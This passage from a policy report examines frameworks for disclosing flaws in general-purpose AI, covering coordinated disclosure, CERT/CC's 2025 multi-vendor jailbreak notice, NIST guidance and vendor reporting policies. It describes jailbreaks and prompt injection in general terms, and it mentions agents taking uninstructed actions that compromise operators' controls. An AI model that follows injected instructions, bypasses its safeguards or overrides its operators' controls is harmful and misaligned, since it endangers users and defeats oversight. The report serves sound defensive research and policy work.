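# Government disclosure frameworks for flaws in general-purpose AI

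## What an AI flaw is and how software flaws are disclosed

A disclosure framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules for whom to tell about a flaw in an AI system, who has to act on it, and what other companies, governments and the public learn about it. The rules matter most for general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers, the companies and groups that develop models usable for many tasks and make them available to others. Software companies have developed disclosure customs over about thirty years, but AI providers have few settled ones.

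Suppose a researcher finds a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, which is a technique that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse, and it works on models from three providers. She can write to all three and fill in three different forms, or write to one and hope that its staff tell the others. She can also go to a government agency, or post the technique online, where both the providers and everyone who wants to use it will see it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a shared reporting form in *FLARE-AI*, write that AI researchers came to them more than once with flaws that affected several developers and asked where to report them. Often the answer was several reporting systems, each with its own requirements.

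In one real case of this sort, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that helps finders and vendors handle software flaws, received reports of two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from several companies. According to its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five companies therefore had 50 days before publication, and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft among the companies notified. It includes one reply, from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. The summary mentions that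 various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but the notice records no statement from the other six companies and does not show which companies fixed what.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

DeepSeek's objection was about what counts as a vulnerability, and specialists use that word and related terms in different ways. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The CERT Coordination Center, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, defines a software vulnerability similarly, but counts only violations of a security policy. An incident is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

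A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability in the same words and distinguish the two terms by profession, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security specialists using "vulnerability". This distinction doesn't help much when sorting reports, so it is more practical to define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Vulnerabilities are then the security-related subset of flaws.

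One fault can fall under several of these terms. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two incidents in which lawyers gave courts briefs containing case law that a language model had invented. The filings were incidents. The model's tendency to invent cases was a hazard before the filings, and also a flaw if the provider had presented the model as fit for legal work. It was not a vulnerability in these incidents, because there was no attack. In another example, an assistant with access to a user's email obeys instructions hidden in an incoming message, a fault known as prompt injection. This fault is a flaw, a hazard and a vulnerability, and it leads to an incident when someone uses it to steal email.

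Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. An attacker can exploit one, but the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A jailbroken chatbot may not meet that requirement, because it can give dangerous instructions while leaking no data and running normally.

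### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of telling the vendor about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before making the flaw public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

Suppose a researcher notices that a file-sharing program lets strangers read private files. She is the finder, and usually also the reporter, who writes to the vendor, the company that makes the program. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the same fault affects many companies' products, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which receives reports, finds the affected parties and coordinates their response. The vendor's analysts then triage the report by checking that the fault is real, seeing whether they already know of it, and ranking it against their other work.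 Engineers write and test a patch, or a workaround if they can't produce a patch, and the reporter confirms that the fix works.

Meanwhile, both sides keep the fault from the public under an agreement called an embargo. According to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), publicizing a fault can help attackers until a remedy is available. An embargo can fail if someone leaks the fault, which becomes more likely as more parties join and more time passes, or if a second person finds it. Evidence that attackers already use the fault is a strong reason to publish sooner. When the embargo ends, the vendor, the reporter or the coordinator publishes an advisory. The patch protects nobody until customers, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, install it.

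The advisory usually carries a CVE number. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that the MITRE Corporation manages the CVE system, authorises other organisations to issue numbers within their own areas, and handles disputes. OpenAI is one of those organisations (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's staff often reserve a number once they have confirmed a fault and begun work on it, and keep the entry unpublished until disclosure. The number lets vendors, customers and researchers know that they are discussing the same fault. Other reference systems build on it: a standard list of product names, a list of types of weakness and a severity score. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the catalogue held about 327,000 records.

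Vendors attract reports in two ways. A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) sets out how to report a fault, what is in scope and how the vendor will respond, and it often promises reporters some protection from legal action. A bug bounty also pays people for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) review earlier research and conclude that bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work, but that the people who submit them complain of slow replies and disputes over severity. At a July forum on AI-assisted discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described rising report volumes that add work at every stage from triage to assigning CVE numbers.

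### Why AI flaws fit this process badly

Not everyone agrees that AI needs its own disclosure process, and Piao and colleagues set out both positions. One is that attacks on AI exploit rules a model inferred from data, not instructions a programmer wrote, so the usual picture of an attack does not cover them. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The CVE program's AI working group leans towards the second position. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

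This seems right for leaks and break-ins, which the existing process can handle. The process helps much less when a model invents court cases or gives help its provider wanted it to refuse. OpenAI's CVE policy makes a similar distinction. It covers technical security vulnerabilities but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and directs reports of those to separate channels. The researcher who found the three-provider bypass would therefore get no CVE number from OpenAI to serve as a shared name for it. CERT/CC published the 2025 jailbreaks under its own number, VU#667211.

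AI flaws are hard to define partly because everyone expects models to make mistakes, whereas the file-sharing program either lets strangers in or does not. A spam filter will always miss some spam, so Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once, which rules out a single numerical threshold for what counts as a flaw.

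In a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people wrote 200 flaw reports in two days on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model. McGregor and colleagues most often rejected reports that gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. They introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 bounties for systematic failures, but stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. One security engineer, annoyed when the judges rejected his single prompts, learned to assemble proper evidence and left with $2,350. A good AI flaw report is more like a small experiment than a bug report. It takes more work to write, and the judges compared checking each one to a miniature peer review.

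A finder also needs a statement of intent that the behaviour violates, and often there is none. OLMo had a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and limits, but its wording was broad enough that it could be read as promising legal advice. A policy researcher showed that OLMo gave such advice freely and that some of it was wrong or invented. The organisers responded by editing the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect the edit to reduce the risk substantially among responsible users, presumably those who read model cards. Other reports raised questions that no card could settle, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user asked, and because laws and taboos differ between countries.

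Repair is also less definite for AI flaws than for software flaws. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. Providers can also put a filter around the model, and then the fault may lie in how the two are connected. At DEF CON, the judges discovered while processing reports that they had connected OLMo to its filter more permissively than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not see this. Most consumer models run on the provider's own servers, where users cannot tell one version from the next. Once the provider changes the system, the reporter can no longer reproduce the fault, so she cannot easily confirm the repair. A later version may also bring the fault back.

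AI flaws can also transfer between models and products. Software vendors share components too, and CERT/CC has long dealt with flaws that affect many vendors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws this parallel and calls for coordination centres that route AI flaw reports to whoever subscribes to a given model or type of impact. The parallel is close when many products run on one model. A single flaw can then recur across dozens of products, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes, but a coordinator can trace who uses the model. The 2025 jailbreaks were harder to trace because chatbots from competing companies failed on nearly identical wording, and CERT/CC's notice names no component that they share. Without a known shared component, the only way to learn who is affected is to try the technique on every model.

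Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They can release a better version later, but they cannot recall the copies. Old software also stays in use unpatched, but the owner of an unpatched server usually wants the patch, whereas someone who keeps a model because its safeguards fail doesn't want them fixed. An embargo assumes that publishing the flaw will eventually do more good than harm, and for released weights it is hard to say when that will be.

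### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Security specialists had already raised parts of this problem. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, discussed what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, applied vulnerability disclosure to attacks on AI. Cattell and colleagues seem to have been the first to work out a full process, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure, for flaws that can cause problems without an attacker.

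The proposal defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This is narrower than the definition Longpre and colleagues later used, which also counts violations of implicit policies. Because the definition depends on intent and scope, the proposal starts with a fuller model card from vendors. The intent section states what the system is for, precisely enough to test. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. The scope section lists known faults that the vendor will not or cannot fix within a year.

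A user then submits sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the card rules out the behaviour. It can reject the report or ask for more data. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential vendor data, for instance to see whether the user selected only the bad outputs. Accepted flaws enter a catalogue modelled on CVE, and an automated system reruns the samples on later versions of the model to check whether the flaw has returned.

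This approach deals sensibly with probabilistic behaviour and undefined intent, but it lets the vendor set the standard. A short card makes few claims that a model could violate, and Cattell and colleagues concede that the card for a base model that the French company Mistral released for others to build on was too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, under which faults in a particular use become reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the card never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people are enough. The approach helps less with flaws that transfer between models. Because each card sets its own standard, the three-provider bypass could be an accepted flaw at one company and out of scope at another, while the third has no usable card.

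The DEF CON trial was the proposal's first test. Before it, a co-author wrote in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper did not discuss the process's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tried the process. The trial showed that hackers could learn to write systematic reports with coaching from judges in the room. The panel came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how an independent panel would work, and because it covered only one developer's model, it gives none about flaws that several providers share.

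### Four flows of information

What the researcher knows about her three-provider bypass can travel along four routes, and a framework can set different rules for each.

- Finder to provider. The provider's engineers need the full detail: the prompts, the model version, and whether she used the website or a programming interface. Rules here concern where she sends it, what reply she can expect and whether she risks a lawsuit or a ban.
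- Provider to provider. The company that hears first can warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and they blame competitive incentives for part of the silence.
- Provider to government. Officials may want to hear of a serious flaw before anyone exploits it, or only of incidents that have already done harm. Those are different duties, and they call for different deadlines.
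- Provider to public. Users and companies that build on a model need to know its limits, but seldom need the working technique. Rules here settle what the provider publishes and when.

A coordinator can use more than one of these routes, as CERT/CC did in 2025 when it notified seven companies and then published. Finders can also skip the provider and report to a coordinator, an agency or social media. A framework influences that choice mainly by how well it makes reporting to the provider work. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports is a potential target for attackers looking for unpatched faults, so a government that asks providers for every report must also protect those reports.

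## What US risk management and misuse guidance already says about flaws

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, already has voluntary guidance on parts of these routes. It published a general framework for AI risk in 2023, a supplement on generative AI in 2024, and two drafts of guidelines on misuse. The general framework applies to AI faults of every kind but gives little detail. The misuse guidelines are much more specific and include disclosure policies, safe harbours and bounties. However, they cover only flaws that could help someone do deliberate harm, and NIST does not appear to have finished them.

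### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes what an organisation that builds or uses AI should have in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides this into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities. "Map" covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what might go wrong. "Measure" covers testing the system and tracking risks, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how to respond to incidents. Each function has numbered subcategories, most of which describe an outcome in one sentence. NIST notes that the subcategories are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them.

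Five subcategories bear on flaw reports:

- GOVERN 4.3: practices "to enable AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing".
- GOVERN 5.1: policies "to collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system.
- MEASURE 3.3: processes for "end users and impacted communities to report problems and appeal system outcomes".
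- MANAGE 4.1: a monitoring plan for released systems, with ways of "capturing and evaluating input from users and other relevant AI actors".
- MANAGE 4.3: notice of incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities".

A provider that takes this guidance seriously will give outsiders a way to report flaws and have someone read the reports. But a provider could also claim to meet GOVERN 5.1 with a web form and take months to answer. That subcategory covers feedback on "potential individual and societal impacts", so a technical report of a safeguard bypass fits best if the researcher also explains what harm could follow.

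MANAGE 4.3 comes closest to disclosure. Because it refers to "errors", it can cover faults that have hurt nobody, which many incident rules don't. But it doesn't specify who communicates, how soon, or which actors are relevant, so it is unclear whether a competitor whose model fails on the same wording would count. *MANAGE-4.3*, an entry on the compliance website myctrl.tools, adds examples of what to record about an error: how someone identified it, which incidents relate to it, whether the organisation has repaired it, and how the repair can reach everyone affected. Those records would help companies that built products on the faulty model more than they would help a rival with a different model, which would need its own repair.

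Under the framework, customers also monitor for problems themselves. A company that builds on a pre-trained model monitors it as part of regular maintenance (MANAGE 3.2) and has contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems (GOVERN 6.2). But a customer usually can't see a safeguard weakness until someone exploits it or the provider tells them.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, applies the AI RMF to models that produce text, images and other content. A public working group that informed it focused on four subjects, including incident disclosure.

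The profile's appendix on disclosure defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to certain harms. These are harm to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because some harm must occur, a researcher's demonstration that a model will give dangerous help reveals a flaw but does not count as an incident under this definition.

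In July 2024, NIST wrote, "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents." Public databases recorded some incidents, but their operators decided case by case what to include, and some based their decisions on the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that organisations consider developing guidelines for public incident reporting that set out who is responsible for what. It also recommended keeping logs, version histories and records of changes. Version histories would also help people who report flaws.

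The profile also includes a warning from NIST about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. This is close to the problem of transferable flaws, though the 2025 jailbreaks were somewhat different because they worked on competing companies' models. The appendix on incident disclosure has no procedure for warning organisations that share a model about a common fault.

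### The draft misuse guidelines

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second draft, 2025) is the most detailed US text on AI flaws. The first draft came out six months earlier, in 2024. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is good at, or could easily be modified for, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The guidelines are mainly for the companies that first develop such models.

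The second draft has seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the company manages it. For each objective, NIST lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and examples of documents that would show a company had done so. Companies may use other practices that achieve the same objective.

NIST defines model flaws as "Issues in a model that could lead to misuse risk", and gives security vulnerabilities and weak safeguards as examples. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A jailbreak is clearly a flaw under this definition, even if it leaks no data and nobody has used it for harm, which settles DeepSeek's 2025 objection for this purpose. The definition is narrower than the one Longpre and colleagues use because it leaves out faults that don't involve deliberate misuse, such as a model's tendency to invent court cases.

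NIST says users can report model flaws to "actors across the AI supply chain". Its list of these actors includes developers, cloud companies, app stores, auditors and government agencies, so someone who finds a flaw can't tell from the phrase where to report it. The practices on reporting are more helpful.

#### Receiving reports

In Practice 6.3, on reporting channels, NIST recommends that a provider protect and reward people who report problems that could lead to misuse, and resolve concerns from the public, employees and contractors "in a timely fashion". The provider should also tell employees and contractors about the problems it has identified, where appropriate. It should document its policies on internal and external reporting and keep, for internal use, a summary of possible limits of its evaluations and safeguards, weaknesses in its risk management, and errors in its earlier disclosures.

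Practice 6.4 matters most to outside researchers. Under it, the provider publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) for model flaws, which covers how reporters should disclose flaws to the public. The provider also publishes a safe harbour policy promising not to sue safety researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and comply with the VDP. NIST suggests that providers consider giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. The documentation consists of the two policies, a summary of the promise not to take legal action, and a description of how vetted researchers get access.

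This gives the provider considerable control, because it writes the policy on which the protection depends. Suppose one company's VDP forbids reporters from discussing a flaw with anyone else until the company has fixed it. The researcher with the three-provider bypass would lose that company's protection if she warned the other two. Practice 6.4 does not rule out such a clause. To ensure that reports of shared flaws can reach every affected provider, a framework would have to state that contacting another affected provider, or a coordinator, counts as complying with the policy. How far a company's promise protects anyone legally is a separate question.

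The promise can also conflict with one of the example safeguards in an appendix, where NIST suggests that providers limit the accounts of users who try to circumvent safeguards. A researcher testing a bypass is trying to circumvent safeguards, and her requests may look much like an attacker's. A provider can follow both recommendations only if it can tell researchers from attackers, for example by registering researchers beforehand or by restoring their accounts on appeal.

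Under Practice 6.5, the provider pays researchers for flaws they find and disclose according to the VDP, and documents the bounty's terms and how to submit flaws. NIST refers providers to the norms of software bug bounties, but these need some adjustment, as the DEF CON organisers found when they paid for single jailbreak prompts.

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, usually on the provider's behalf. NIST recommends that a provider consider what may become public about circumventing its safeguards, when it would hear of a flaw relative to the public, and whether it could fix the flaw quickly. These questions also decide the length of an embargo, but NIST uses them here only to estimate risk and suggests no embargo period. The documentation for this practice describes each exercise and the testers' resources, and summarises the results.

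#### Sharing what the provider knows

The last objective concerns what the provider discloses outside the company. Under Practice 7.1, the provider regularly publishes a transparency report, for instance with each major new version of a model. This report, the only document the practice requires, covers the provider's evaluation methods and results, its safeguards, relevant information about training data, and steps that companies building on the model should take against misuse. NIST accepts that a provider should leave out details that would endanger the public or make the safeguards ineffective.

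Under Practice 7.2, the provider shares more detailed information with other developers and with companies that use its models. This includes at least the documentation for every other practice and threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model, for what task and with what result. The provider also documents who receives which kinds of information. A competitor could therefore receive a summary of red-team results and learn that a particular safeguard is weak, but not necessarily the technique that gets around it. The summary would cover the provider's own exercises, not reports from outsiders. NIST also allows providers to share less when the information is sensitive.

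Under Practice 7.3, which covers actual misuse, the provider decides which events to report, puts verified reports into a standard format, and shares them with third parties such as AI incident databases and other developers. The provider documents this process with an example of a reportable incident and who would receive the report.

### One bypass under both texts

The three-provider bypass from the previous section illustrates the differences. Suppose all three companies follow the guidance and the researcher writes to only one of them.

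| What happens | Who hears under the AI RMF | Who hears under draft NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports the bypass | The provider she chose, through its feedback process (GOVERN 5.1) | The provider she chose, under its VDP (6.4) |
| The provider confirms it | The team that develops or deploys the model (GOVERN 5.2) | Employees and contractors, where appropriate (6.3) |
| The provider strengthens its safeguards | "Relevant AI actors" and affected communities, if the provider treats the bypass as an error (MANAGE 4.3) | Readers of the next transparency report, in general terms (7.1) |
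| The other two models stay exposed | Their providers, if the first provider considers them relevant (MANAGE 4.3) | Their providers may get threat profiles and summaries of practices (7.2), but no practice sends them the report |
| Someone uses the bypass to cause harm | Relevant AI actors and affected communities (MANAGE 4.3) | Incident databases and other developers, once the provider has verified the misuse (7.3) |

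No row shows the first provider telling the government about the bypass before anyone uses it. Under the draft, the other two providers get a specific report only in the last row, after the harm that a warning might have prevented. They would be better off if the researcher wrote to all three providers, but the system would then depend on her knowing that the bypass also works on the others' models and having time to deal with three policies.

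### What the guidance leaves out

The main practices in NIST AI 800-1 have five gaps that matter for a disclosure framework.

NIST's misuse guidance does not cover flaws unrelated to deliberate misuse. It explicitly excludes accidental harm to public safety, and it leaves out many smaller, specialised models. A provider that receives a report of a model inventing legal or medical information has to rely on the brief outcomes in the AI RMF. This gap looks fairly easy to close. A reporting channel, a promise not to sue and a bounty all work the same way whether or not there is an attacker, so NIST could widen the definition of a model flaw and keep most of Practices 6.3 to 6.5. The harder part would be setting a rule for which reports count, since providers would receive many more reports of ordinary mistakes.

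NIST also sets no deadlines for acknowledging a report, deciding on it or fixing the flaw. The phrase "in a timely fashion" could mean a week or half a year. A VDP must explain how the company will respond, so a provider could include its own deadlines. But it could not tell from the draft whether the 50 days that CERT/CC gave the first companies in 2025 were reasonable.

The guidance also lacks a severity scale. Under the AI RMF, organisations prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. In Practice 1.3 of the draft, NIST also recommends that providers estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat profile, and compare the model with tools that attackers already have. A provider could assess a reported bypass similarly by asking which harmful tasks it enables and how much easier it makes them. But two companies could rate the same bypass differently, and the practices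 contain no common scale for comparing their ratings.

NIST's guidance doesn't set out how reports of flaws that transfer between models should reach other affected developers. Other developers may receive threat profiles under Practice 7.2 and reports of misuse under Practice 7.3. Neither practice covers a bypass that has not yet led to an incident, since it is more specific than a threat profile and there is no misuse to report. NIST doesn't ask the provider that receives a report to check whether other companies' models have the same flaw, or name a coordinator that could.

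Finally, the guidance does not call for providers to notify the government of unexploited flaws. Under Practice 6.1, providers work with law enforcement, among others, to track real misuse. NIST also mentions that a provider might share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities, but this limits who sees the documents and creates no expectation that the provider will alert an agency when it learns of a serious bypass.

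NIST may have had good reason to leave some of this out. It wrote the draft for individual companies managing their own risk, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A company can fill several of the gaps itself by adding deadlines, a severity scale and a wider definition of flaws to its VDP. But routing and government notice depend on other parties, because they need a known contact at the receiving end, rules for protecting the information, and some agreement on what is serious enough to send. Since the guidance is voluntary, a provider can ignore all of it unless a law or contract makes it binding.

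### Comments on the two drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The request most relevant to disclosure, for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after a model's release, came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center also asked NIST to separate predictable risks from context-dependent ones, and to address systems in which several AI agents interact and misuse can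 spread from one to another.

Practice 7.3 in the second draft meets at least part of the request for incident reporting. It does not address unexploited flaws, but neither would the mechanism ITIF described, which would track misuse. Flaw disclosure was not among the five main changes NIST listed when it announced the second draft. Those were more material on evaluating models, new appendices on cyber risk and on chemical and biological risk, a clearer focus on the risk a model adds to existing risks, more attention to open models, and guidance for companies across the supply chain.

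Comments on the second draft also seem to have focused on other subjects. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, welcomed the added supply chain guidance and proposed five changes, the first on risk thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a California think tank, drew its comments from its own reports on malicious use, AI in cybersecurity and past compliance failures.

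### Where the draft stands in late 2026

Comments on the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The draft rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the text. The NIST unit that wrote it, the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a March 2026 overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) listed NIST AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, which cover automated evaluations, statistical models for evaluations and monitoring after release. It also announced coming guidelines on agent security and on stopping competitors from copying a model by training on its outputs. The overview did not mention NIST AI 800-1. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing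 misuse risk*, still lists the draft as in consultation, though the entry may be out of date. Providers can use the draft's practices but can't treat them as NIST's settled position.

NIST is also revising the AI RMF. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). None of those subjects bears directly on flaw reporting, so the five subcategories may survive, but their wording could change. NIST also announced an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

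### Newer guidance on incidents

NIST's more recent work concerns incidents more than flaws. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed two categories. An AI cybersecurity incident actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, a connected system, or information stored on them. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm. The word "imminently" lets the cybersecurity category include some events before any damage occurs, but the AI-induced category, which covers most jailbreaks that give dangerous help, requires harm to have occurred. The three-provider bypass would probably fit neither category until someone used it.

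The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, explicitly separated flaws from incidents at the same workshop. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list jailbreaks as an example of what companies share continuously with one another, and describe incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying event. The Forum warned against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting duties. This concern is reasonable because a company that had to file a government report whenever it warned a competitor might warn competitors less often. But the distinction also suits the Forum's members, because it keeps flaws that nobody has exploited out of mandatory reports.

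On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) developed them with NSA and CISA. CAISSI is presumably CAISI under a new name, since a recent executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

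The practices centre on what the agencies call SI control incidents, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes as occurrences in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies ask developers to share information about control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Reporting near-misses would alert the government closer to when a company first learns of a weakness. But an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is directing it, so the practices would not cover the three-provider bypass even after someone had used it.

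NIST has since published a report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes participants' recommendations for common reporting formats, shared terms for classifying incidents, and contracts that require vendors to notify customers. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and the update could cover harm from misuse and malfunction. A flaw framework could use some of these changes too. For example, a common format for incident reports could include a field for the flaw behind the incident, so that other providers know what to test.

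In January 2026 NIST requested views on the security of AI agents and received about 400 submissions. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings, *Securing AI Agents* (2026), lists calls from Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network for an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal incident definitions don't fit an agent that causes harm while acting with authorisation.

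CAISI does learn about some unexploited flaws by looking for them. According to NIST's March overview, its agreements with AI companies can include access to models before and after release, a waiver of the terms of service so that staff can try to jailbreak the models, and confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards. Providers therefore learn what the government finds, but the agreements don't give the government what outside researchers have told providers, or pass the results to other companies whose models may share the flaw.

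For ordinary software, the government has gone further. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. It collects software vulnerabilities that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs with vendors. An AI company can use it to report an unexploited flaw that its model found in someone else's software, but Gold Eagle does not cover flaws in the model itself.

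## How providers take in flaw reports today

In its draft misuse guidelines, NIST recommends that a provider publish a disclosure policy for model flaws and pay for good reports. Few AI companies do both. Of the 264 AI vendors examined in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a fault of any kind, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The best-known model developers usually have a channel, but they tend to reject jailbreak reports or accept them only from approved researchers.

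### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues took their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which websites use to show where to report a fault. They may have missed some channels, but they argue that a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss them too. The sample leaves out most smaller firms that build ready-made AI components into their products. A preliminary look suggested that those firms' policies do not address AI flaws, so the figures for the whole industry are probably worse.

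Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws, whereas 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms had no channel. A rule that only required every company to publish an address would therefore change little for GPAI providers. Which reports the channel accepts matters more for them, and the policies on this differ widely by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | In scope |
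|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The percentages are shares of the mentions, not of all vendors, and the numbers are very small. At most three of the 264 AI vendors explicitly accepted jailbreaks, and one more policy in favour would raise the figure from 27% to about 33%. (Piao and colleagues also give 17% for hallucinations in one place, but one in seven is 14%.) Even so, the overall pattern is clear enough. Vendors accept reports of flaws that threaten their systems, their customers' data or their intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept reports about the content of a model's output.

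Vendors most often excluded a flaw on the grounds that it had no demonstrable security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Some wrote that such flaws can't be reproduced consistently, pose little risk, or have no direct fix. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty but weaker ones for refusing to read a report, because the vendor often can't judge a flaw's impact before reading the report.

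### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

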